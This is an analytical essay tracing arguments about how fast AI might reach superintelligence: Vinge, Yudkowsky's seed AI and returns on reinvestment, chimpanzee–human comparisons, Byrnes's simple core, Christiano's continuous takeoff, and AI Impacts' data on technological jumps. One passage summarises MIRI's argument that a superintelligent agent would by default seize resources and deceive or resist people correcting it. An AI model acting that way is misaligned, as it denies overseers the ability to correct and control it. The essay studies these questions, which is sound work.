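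Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent themselves, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become superhuman through close links with computers, or through biology. An idealized agent would fit only the first of these. He thought that enhancing people was very likely easier than building pure AI, and the projects he suggested for doing so included entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments.

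So at least one influential writer expected a sudden change without assuming that a single self-modifying program would cause it. His argument for suddenness was thin, though. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them in the world, and he expected superhuman minds to do this even faster. This is a reason to expect much faster progress, but we can't infer from it how wide the gap would be between the last ordinary system and the first superhuman one. He also described how the runaway might never start. If people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, progress in hardware would level off, leaving very powerful machines that never "wake up".

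### Yudkowsky's doublings

Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" online in November 1996, when some of his readers already knew the word "Singularity." He wanted to stress how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and he offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The wording may have changed since then, as a commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than one updated in 2000.

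The opening lines, which Papworth (2005) copied into the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reach the argument by adding a few words at a time. Computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every two subjective years of work. The last change matters because a mind running at double speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. If AIs as good as human chip designers take over the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and each after that takes half as long as the one before:

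| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time since human level | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 16 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so on paper the speed passes every limit within four years. Chalmers points out that this explosion of speed and Good's explosion of intelligence could each happen without the other. If each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both become infinite within the same four years, were it not for physical limits.

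All this assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the periods shrink by a quarter each time, and the limit arrives after eight years. If each takes twice as much work, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and computers keep doubling in speed every two years. Faster designers also don't make a chip factory run faster. If every new generation has to spend a month in the factory, the doublings can never come more often than once a month.

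The AIs in this argument do the same job as the engineers they replace, and the argument doesn't depend on their goals or on whether they can read their own code. Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends to get the date, 2021. Chalmers notes that by 2010 Yudkowsky had marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed the date or the argument from hardware.

He returned to the hardware loop in his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he imagined Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998. He doubted that their progress would slow all the way to its 1998 rate. He evidently thought that better computers sped up progress less while humans still did the designing.

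### The plan to build a seed AI

The idea of a program that rewrites itself came in with the seed AI. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI would understand its own source code and keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent nanotechnology. In Solomonoff's equations and the 1996 essay, AIs improve the chips that future AIs will run on, whereas a seed AI improves its own program. To do this, it needs the self-knowledge that ideal agents have by definition.

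This was a plan as well as a prediction. On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for reaching the Singularity through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010. It proposed an institution to carry out the strategy, and the Singularity Institute began that July. *Milestones for GISAI*, a post on a mailing list about the project, lists the stages of the work in order. Once the AI could rewrite itself in machine code of its own making, the work would look "more like teaching and less like programming".

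In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that he designed for an extremely powerful AI arising from an "ultrarapid takeoff" partly as a precaution and partly because he thought it the most likely scenario. He assumed by default a single seed AI with, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. Elsewhere he described a "hard takeoff" as one that takes weeks or hours.

The same document contains an early, informal theory of agents, and its reasoning supports the defence. Yudkowsky argued that a mind without goals would take actions that cancel each other out, and that in an AI that modifies itself, this incoherence would soon destroy the mind. He assumed self-modification and concluded that the AI would need coherent goals, rather than starting from coherent goals and concluding that improvement would be quick.

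A year later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described a mind that was far from ideal. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He thought intelligence needed many specialized parts that depend on one another. He also didn't expect self-improvement to be an easy way to get AI started, because human programmers would probably do nearly all the important work in the early stages. He said he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would then go. He still concluded, mostly from human evolution, that AI would not spend long at the human level. If his expectation had depended on a belief in simple, ideal minds, the ideas in this paper should have weakened it.

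### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

On his personal website, in text that seems to date from about 2006, Yudkowsky introduces his work in an order that supports the defence. He begins with Good's intelligence explosion. Then he imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, he argues, an AI able to modify itself precisely would tend to keep its original goals, so the goals of the first self-improving mind might determine the future. He describes his research programme only after this. Its aim was to develop a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself, including the part that does the modifying.

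MIRI's first technical papers followed this programme. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, begins with the aim of modelling self-modification in AI. The paper describes agents that approve building successors very like themselves, with similar goals. A researcher who did not expect AI to rewrite itself or build its own successors would have had little reason to start with this problem.

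Researchers also had a more practical reason to choose this problem. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one defender conceded that it was neither obvious nor certain that this mathematics would bring anyone closer to a friendly AI. But the defender thought it was more valuable than purely verbal argument, because it gave researchers a well-defined problem and let them test whether a proof worked.

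The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which appeared after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives a broader motive. It argues that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default a superintelligent agent would have a reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it. Researchers therefore have to work out how to build an agent that doesn't behave this way. This picture of agents supports the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous whether it took a week or thirty years to arrive. The tiling paper is thus better evidence than the agenda that MIRI built its theory because of self-improvement in particular, though the theory did not come first in either case.

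### Was self-improvement mainly an answer to sceptics?

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the older writing in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* in 2022, after hearing Ngo's criticism from several other people. They said the critics had forgotten whom MIRI was arguing with. Around 2008, most people either ignored advanced AI or thought it could not go far beyond humans. Hanson held that human power lies in culture, which a single superintelligence could not surpass. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computing to keep improving at its old rate even after AI could help with the research. MIRI answered all of them with recursive self-improvement, a reason to think that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly leave humans far behind.

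Soares and Bensinger say that this was the important conclusion, not "expect seed AI". They call the argument conservative and think AlphaZero vindicated it by showing that AI could surpass people at some things without improving itself first. But they concede that a seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses before deep learning. In 2003, they explain, no approach to AI worked well, so it was reasonable to think that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who did understand it could then write a small, clean program to take over improving itself. They also accept that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go.

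A commenter objected that this account leaves out the Singularity Institute's aim of building a seed AI, citing the institute's website from about 2006. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". If the institute did aim to build a seed AI, self-improvement was central to the future its founders expected, not just a way to show sceptics that AI could go far.

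The commenter is right about the plan. Yudkowsky published his strategy in 2000, well before either of his debates with Hanson. In 2002 he wrote that he was pursuing general intelligence as a means to seed AI, and seed AI as a means to AI beyond the human level. LessWrong's wiki page *Seed AI* once listed the institute among organizations trying to build a seed AI, and an editor later flagged the page as out of date because it still included this. Soares, who joined the field in 2013 or 2014, acknowledges that he was not there at the time.

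The same 2002 paper also offers contemporary evidence for part of the Soares–Bensinger account. In it, Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers were reluctant even to discuss human-level AI and would not consider anything beyond it. So he was answering sceptics while also planning to build such an AI. The need to answer sceptics can explain why he wrote about self-improvement so often, but not why he believed in it enough to found an institute. AlphaZero doesn't settle the matter either. It confirmed that machines can far surpass people at board games, which is a weaker claim than that a program will surpass them in every field by rewriting its own code.

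The early arguments show that neither MIRI's technical programme nor the informal agent picture created the expectation. Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and, in 1996, Yudkowsky all reached it without assuming a program that understands itself. But Yudkowsky's expectation in 2001 was more specific than these earlier accounts. Solomonoff described a growing population of artificial scientists on a budget, and Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, two of them through enhanced people. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a single program improves itself without outside help and ends up with power over everyone else. The agent picture wasn't the source of the expected speed, since Vinge had already talked about a change within days. It contributed the idea of a single program and a reason why that program could do without the rest of the world.

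The agent picture may also have helped the expectation survive. On the website where he set out his research programme, Yudkowsky declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete. That included the hardware argument, the plan of 2000 and the design of 2001. He still expected an intelligence explosion, and by 2008 he was basing his case on an AI's access to its own source code, as well as on arguments from evolution that don't depend on such access.

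## The view that the expectation rests on evolution and on returns to intelligence

In 2018 Christiano asked people who expected a fast takeoff for historical examples of the kind of breakthrough they had in mind. Yudkowsky answered three years later with a list that began and ended with humans and chimpanzees and included fission weapons, the Wright brothers and two AI systems from DeepMind.

Yudkowsky and several others who expect a sudden takeoff base much of their argument on the history of the human brain. The rest concerns how much a mind gains from thinking when it can use those gains to think better. If these are the real grounds for the expectation, people can reach it without reasoning about ideal agents.

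### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to put the investment question in a form that researchers could work on. An AI, or a population of AIs, can put its work into getting more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms. These allow more or better thinking, which can be used to make further improvements. He called the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and thought the dispute about an intelligence explosion came down to how large those returns are.

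He returned to his 2008 comparison with a nuclear pile, this time using figures from the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, and the reaction grows only if k is above 1. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in small steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time it would not level off. The count kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down twenty-eight minutes later.

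At that point k was 1.0006. The growth was slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, k was 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky used the uranium example because Fermi understood atoms well enough to predict a change that nobody could have inferred from the earlier measurements. He did not mean that AI will behave like uranium. We don't understand minds as well as Fermi understood atoms, so Yudkowsky hoped to settle only whether k for AI is below 1, a little above it or far above it.

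He described a scenario for each case. If k is below 1, self-improvement stalls. Most search problems get exponentially harder, so an AI that puts w units of work into itself might gain only log(w). With 1,000 units and logarithms to base ten, it gains 3. Reinvesting the 3 raises the gain to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy until output takes between a month and a year to double, a view he attributed to Hanson. If k is far above 1, an AI rewrites its software or gains access to existing servers, and becomes much smarter before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

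In 2021 Yudkowsky used the comparison against Christiano, who had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. He replied, correctly, that a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 have hugely different results. Over 10,000 generations, a thousand neutrons would dwindle to nothing at 0.999 and grow to about 22 million at 1.001.

But how soon the difference shows depends on how long a generation takes. At the pace in the Chicago example, prompt neutrons go through 10,000 generations in about a second. If each generation of AI took three months to train, a k of 1.001 would take about 173 years to produce one doubling. So a threshold at 1 produces a sudden takeoff only if k goes well past 1 or the generations are very short, and we need evidence about minds to know whether either condition holds.

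Yudkowsky collected a dozen observations, which support different conclusions. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in rating. Yet Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and used about a fifth of the computing power. Programmers had found better algorithms. The number of scientific papers doubles roughly every twenty-seven years, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than in the previous forty years.

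He concluded that no single law governs the returns to thinking, and he wanted models of the underlying causes rather than a choice of whichever historical curve one likes best. He cited the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a past relationship, such as that between inflation and unemployment, can break down when a new policy changes the behaviour behind it. His own 2008 argument about Moore's law has the same form.

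He used human evolution to argue against the fizzle. If better brains became exponentially harder to find, each step towards humans should have taken natural selection far longer than the step before. But it did not take ten times as long to get from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens as from Australopithecus to Homo erectus. He called this version "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a more careful one reached roughly the same conclusion. Natural selection is also slow. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can write a mechanism with hundreds of interlocking parts in a day.

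This is decent evidence that returns did not collapse between apes and people, but much weaker evidence for a jump. Our ancestors' brains improved at a fairly steady rate over millions of years, with Homo erectus as one of the intermediate stages. To use human evolution as evidence for a jump, one has to show that a small change in the brain produced a huge change in what its owner could do.

### Chimpanzees and humans

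The human brain has about four times as much cortex as a chimpanzee's, but the two have much the same design. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added very many since the two lines split. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the technology in a human brain, but they have less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world.

Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting each other, not for building spacecraft. Yet the same kind of brain can design a nuclear plant, which takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else. Yudkowsky inferred that some small change in a mind's design turns a creature that does a few things well into one that can learn almost anything. Evolution produced that change without foresight, so AI developers may also come upon it by accident. They could then give their AI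 a hundred times as many chips, and it could run some of its thoughts ten thousand times as fast, advantages that no early human had.

Christiano replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution never selected them for usefulness. Evolution steadily improves what it selects for, which is leaving descendants, while other traits can change very fast as a side effect. A breeder who chose dogs only for their coats might find one litter suddenly much faster than the last, but a breeder of racing dogs would see speed rise gradually. AI developers are like the breeder of racing dogs because they want useful systems and will take any gain in usefulness they can get. Christiano also thought this was a simpler explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and humans than supposing that intelligence is unlike other technologies.

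Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano had given a reason why AI might take a different path and then assumed that path would be smooth. He argued that chimpanzees can't do physics because their minds aren't general, and that a small design change can make a mind general regardless of what AI developers want. He also asked what the intermediate AI would be. It would have to be general enough to double world output in four years but not general enough to build a better AI, and nobody else could have built a fully general AI in that time.

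He did allow that gradient descent, the method of many small corrections by which developers train neural networks, might follow a smoother path than evolution did. It had already produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had picked up shallow patterns across a huge range of subjects but was not as deep a thinker as an ape. Developers still train the leading models by gradient descent, so this allowance covers most of the AI built since then.

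Ngo had once found the evolutionary argument fairly compelling, but after looking into the details he came to think that much of the human explosion was cultural. Once people could pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated over generations. The shift was sharp because our ancestors had no one to learn from. If another intelligent species had already existed, they could have picked up its culture and developed more gradually. AI systems can learn from humans, who also do whatever the AI can't yet do. Hanson had made a related point to Yudkowsky years before, when he attributed the human lead over chimpanzees to a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture.

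Yudkowsky answered that AI would have other advantages to make up for the missing cultural shift. Developers can run more of an AI, whereas nobody can enlarge a human brain or join two together. He also expected the history of AI to contain odd thresholds, as human history does, and thought people imagine AI's history as smooth only because they don't know it yet. Ngo objected that, in 2021, it was hard to get more out of a trained network by giving it more computing power as it ran. That objection no longer holds, because models now routinely do better when they reason for longer before answering.

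Humans show that a mind can become general without a separate design effort for every subject, and neither Christiano nor Ngo disputes this. But whether AI jumps to that level of generality depends on how many useful systems engineers can find just below it. Unlike evolution, engineers are looking for such systems and have human knowledge to train them on.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. It ran on four of Google's AI chips and reached a superhuman level in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson.

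Hanson had expected progress in AI to depend on stores of specialized knowledge and on components from many different companies. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go theory, and its design was simpler than that of earlier versions. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky's 2008 case for foom had mostly been about self-improvement, but he wrote that these gains looked like foom without any self-improvement. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid gains.

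There are two reasons not to conclude too much from this. Go is a closed game with exact rules, so a program can generate all the practice it needs, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool is little evidence of how much complexity a strong and broad system needs.

Christiano objected that Go had been a neglected problem. Lone programmers had written the Go programs until a large team at DeepMind took up the problem, and he thought it natural for a neglected problem to yield quickly once somebody spends heavily on it. He argued that AGI would not be neglected, because whoever came close to it would be competing with an industry that had spent trillions on research, and would find few easy gains left. He guessed that even for Go, playing strength plotted against research spending would look smooth, though he said he didn't know the history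 in much detail.

This is a good reason not to expect one laboratory to repeat DeepMind's feat with general AI. But it is still possible for a program to improve very quickly through a training procedure that engineers wrote, without changing its own code. Anyone who accepts that narrower point can expect a leap without a seed AI. Yudkowsky drew a second lesson from DeepMind's Go programs in 2021, when he said that the range of ability between a village idiot and Einstein must be a little wider than he used to think, since the programs had needed a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone.

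### A simple core of intelligence

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI used the comparison with human evolution to warn of a "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would start to generalize far beyond its training, while the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not. Similarly, natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but people invented contraception. His argument depends on abilities spreading quickly from one field to many, but not on the AI rewriting itself.

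Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has argued at much greater length for a jump without self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that large language models (LLMs), the AI behind today's chatbots, will never reach superintelligence. He expects somebody to discover a different learning algorithm instead, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he cites the human brain as proof that one exists. The cortex consists of some 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a rather small genome, yet humans have used this one design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. To those who think somebody would have found the algorithm by now, he replies that many elegant proofs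 in mathematics also took a lot of work to find.

He thinks such an AI could learn from scratch to human level on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. He expects that getting from the new algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence will take zero to thirty person-years of research, spread over two years at most. He doesn't rule out that it will happen in a single training run. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in the forecast scenario *AI 2027*.

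He thinks the gap is so short because brains don't learn the way LLMs do. LLMs became useful early by imitating human text, which gave them a great deal of human knowledge before they could work much out for themselves. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself from the start, like the children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them and created their own sign language. Until it could do that, it would be worse than existing LLMs and hardly anyone would notice it. Once it could, adding neurons, running it faster and making more copies would soon make it more capable than humans.

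Byrnes explains this using Bostrom's fraction, optimization power divided by recalcitrance. People who expect LLMs to automate AI research predict a fast takeoff because they think optimization power will rise sharply, whereas he predicts one because he thinks recalcitrance will be low. He also differs from Yudkowsky here. He thinks self-improvement might shorten the last stage, but that an AI good enough at research to improve itself quickly will already be that good at everything else.

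Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker version of the new algorithm would come first. Developers would run it on their largest clusters, and he expected such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. They would also combine it with LLMs and train it on human data to get useful results earlier. He pointed out that LLMs also have a simple core, which would fit in a thirty-page guide, but still took many years of research. He added that progress through the human range was not trivial in Go, and estimated that going from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human's takes thirty to three hundred times as much computing power.

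Byrnes's general answer was that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff has to name a bottleneck that lets AI be impressive but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he could not think of one. Greenblatt suggested that the bottleneck could be computational efficiency, because early versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain to match it, and finding the algorithms to close that gap would take a while.

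Another commenter pointed out that evolution searches by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so an AI with only some of the brain's innovations should be useful for something. Byrnes replied that it would not yet be useful for anything LLMs can't do. The commenter then supposed that the brain had twenty hard innovations and asked why several shouldn't still be missing after that point. This seems to me the weakest point in Byrnes's case, because even a small genome has room for twenty innovations.

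A third objection was that researchers may have already found the core. Several newer designs match the transformer, the network behind LLMs, but don't clearly beat it, so perhaps the algorithm was never the hard part and most of the gains come from scale. Someone replied that these designs might all perform about the same because the whole approach they share is limited.

The starting point for the thirty person-years also depends on how capable LLMs are. Byrnes counts from when the new algorithm first does something impressive that LLMs cannot, so as LLMs improve, the algorithm must be more capable before the count starts, and less progress remains after that. If LLMs were already doing most scientific research by then, a brain-like AI could overtake them within months, and AI as a whole might still not rise far above its trend.

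LLMs have improved a great deal. In early 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes told the podcast host Liron that "plateau" had been the wrong word for their future. He said that if he had made a forecast, he would probably have been surprised by how much LLMs could do. He still thought they struggled more the further they got from anything in books or on the internet.

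### Whether the simple core is the agent picture again

Ngo's change of mind is good evidence that these arguments don't need a theory of agents. He was one of the sharpest critics of that theory, yet he found the argument from human evolution persuasive, and he later turned away from it because of the role of culture. The evidence for these arguments also comes from outside the theory, from brain sizes, genes and games of Go. And people are far from ideally rational, so if a modest change to an ape's brain led to rockets, the cause can't have been coherent goals and a full understanding of one's own workings.

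In 2013, Yudkowsky set aside his usual definition of intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, because he had made it up for other work and thought it might not suit this question. He offered instead to use "intelligence" for whatever comes out of brains that can play chess, price bonds and figure out gravity.

The case on the other side starts with how these writers describe the core. In the interview with Liron, Byrnes said that human brains get their power from reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward, and from planning with a model of the world. He called such methods "consequentialist". Apart from its limited computing power, a system that predicts the results of its actions and picks those with the most reward is close to the agent that maximizes expected utility. Yudkowsky credits a general ability inside the individual brain with achievements that took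 millions of people, writing and thousands of years. Hanson and Ngo look at the same evolutionary history and credit culture. We can't tell from fossils which of them is right, and someone who has spent years thinking about single powerful minds will probably find Yudkowsky's reading more natural.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also involves an ideal agent. Yudkowsky asked how fast a "rational agency" could improve if it were trying to improve as fast as possible and met no obstacles beyond those of the present world. He noted that such an agency would resist being slowed, unlike the uranium bricks in a reactor, which don't push the control rod back out. The agency could be a firm or a population of AIs, so he was not assuming a single mind. He had a sensible reason to assume it would improve as fast as it could, because there is no point in designing an AI to hold back if its top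 speed is low anyway. But the answer to his question would be an upper limit on the speed of takeoff, which is a forecast only if real systems come close to the ideal.

On balance, the belief that intelligence has a compact core is separate from the picture of AI as an ideal agent, and could be true of a system with no goals. Byrnes expects a local takeoff because he thinks the core needs little computing power and little research, and neither depends on the core having goals. But his claim that no useful systems will come just before the takeoff requires the core to learn by trial and reward, because an AI that learned by imitation would be useful long before it was superhuman, as LLMs were.

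## The view that progress would be continuous

Unlike Byrnes, people who expect continuous progress think developers will have useful AI at every level of ability on the way to superintelligence. Christiano (2018) gave the best-known argument for this in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI would be easier to build, so somebody will build it first. That version would still transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. So weaker AI will already have changed the world by the time anyone builds the very powerful kind.

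The argument depends on competition between developers, not on how the AI works inside or whether it has goals. Christiano argued that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train a weaker AI that would still transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. This holds only if several well-funded developers know roughly what to build.

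He gave similar answers to most of the arguments for a jump. Some people expect a jump because powerful AI will be much quicker to deploy than today's AI. He replied that AI of intermediate ability will take an intermediate time to deploy. Others expect a jump when AI removes the last human from some process. He replied that by then the human would be improving the output only modestly, so removing them would not suddenly clear a bottleneck. He saw no reason to think that AGI depends on one missing insight, since few technologies have depended on one. He admitted he might not have understood the intuitions behind expecting a jump. He thought the historical record strongly favoured smooth progress, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception, and said that an argument for a jump in AI nearly as strong as the one for nuclear weapons would have more or less persuaded him.

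### A test based on world output

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. In a slow takeoff, it would grow by an average of 19 per cent a year for four years before it grew by 100 per cent in one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a similar forecast that AI will bring growth of about 50 per cent before 100 per cent, probably with years in between.

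Christiano argued for a slow takeoff but was not certain of it. The blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. In comments on the debate, Christiano put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year one at about 30 per cent, and the chance of the more extreme world Yudkowsky expected at 10 to 20 per cent. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a slow takeoff, as he defined it, a 69 per cent chance, almost the same as his own figure.

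Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, checked the pattern against the past, using longer periods in the same four-to-one ratio. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before 1300. Output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, however, so this isn't strictly an exception. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later doubling may have been a recovery.

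AI could improve smoothly and still fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI has little effect on the economy until it is about to transform it. A commenter on the post worked out roughly how fast AI would have to grow for this to happen, assuming it can simply replace human workers. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples every year. When AI also produces 100, the total is 200. A year later the total is 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about 1 unit and the total was about 101, so output nearly doubled over those four years too, and a little ordinary growth in human output would be enough to pass the test.

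If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 50 units, and takes the total from 150 to 300. Four years earlier the total was 100, so output had grown by only half. The test fails even though AI output grew smoothly and exponentially. The test can also be passed despite a leap in AI's abilities, since ordinary AI could double the economy in four years before some laboratory made the leap. So the test is a good measure of how much warning the economy would give, but not of whether AI's abilities jump.

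### How often technologies have jumped

Christiano treats smooth progress as the normal case, so his argument depends on how often technologies jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) tried to find out. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it has delivered a hundred years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. The investigation called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

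The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one such jump. But the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, partly relying on suggestions from the public, so they treat these figures as a loose upper limit. On average, a trend had only about one large, robust jump per thousand years. Neither of the two AI cases had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate of AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, though that contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

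*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. The largest jump that bears on Christiano's argument came from nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. This fits the wider data, in which trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, against 0.7 for all other trends. The three trends meant to measure overall value had none, although they were also the hardest to measure. If AI developers compete on overall usefulness, as Christiano expects, these figures support his argument.

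The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, supports the other side. Aeroplanes had gradually been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record speed then rose to about four times that of the fastest liner. The jump came from a threshold in what aeroplanes could be used for. Grace notes that people could have foreseen a similar jump in the speed of weapons when the first intercontinental missile was built. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and a ballistic missile has to fly very fast to travel between continents. Forecasting such a jump in AI would require knowing where the threshold is.

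Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Two years earlier, AI Impacts had called the rate extremely low and had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Grace's conclusion weakens the presumption against a jump but doesn't remove it.

AI Impacts had searched for jumps, so its figures couldn't be used to estimate how often an ordinary technology has one. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He read about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the sample. He guessed that about 10 per cent of technologies have a jump that AI Impacts would count as large and robust. He raised this to about 30 per cent for AI, without a formal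 method.

These were quick personal judgments, and some didn't survive criticism. Sempere posted his table under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* because the participants kept mentioning a base rate of 5 per cent, which he thought much too low. He listed the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips, as a possible big jump. A reply cited data showing that the growth in computing per dollar hardly changed when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

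Much of the gap between 5 and 24 per cent arises because the two estimates measure different things. Sempere's figure covers a big jump at any time in a technology's history, as another commenter noted, while the takeoff debate is about a jump at or near human-level AI. Sempere also estimated that if AI has a large jump at all, there is about a 2 per cent chance of it happening in any given year. Multiplying that by 30 per cent gives 0.6 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent for any particular five years. He said his estimates might apply only while humans do the research, so they can't rule out a jump caused by AI taking over that work.

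A third commenter suggested that some technologies start with a jump because the theory comes before the invention. Thomas Savery built the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out how efficient such engines could be. Early engines were very wasteful, and engineers improved them by trial and error. Physicists had the theory before they built the atomic bomb, so they could calculate the most energy a bomb could release and design one to get close to it. This may help explain why people who wanted a theory of intelligence before building AI also expected a jump. Yudkowsky thought in the early 2000s that researchers would have to understand intelligence first, which would make AI more like the bomb. Deep learning has been more like the steam engine, since engineers have improved it with little theory of why it works.

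### Which reasons for a jump need an ideal agent

In a 2018 review, AI Impacts collected eleven reasons to think that AI would be an exception to the usual pattern, and found none of them convincing. The table gives the main answer to each. The last column shows whether the reason, good or bad, depends on an idealized agent.

| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' main answer | Needs an ideal agent? |
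|---|---|---|
| Humans achieve far more than their close relatives | Evolution wasn't selecting for what humans are good at | No |
| Slightly bigger brains seem to bring much more ability | If extra hardware helps so much, developers will already be using a lot of it | No |
| AI will improve AI | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate | Only if one AI has to understand and rewrite itself |
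| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | No |
| Developers can copy a finished AI cheaply | The copies replace slightly worse software | No |
| Finding and training an AI takes more computing than running it | The same answer as for cheap copies | No |
| A new kind of machine may start at a high level | If the ability matters, some broader measure will show earlier progress | No |
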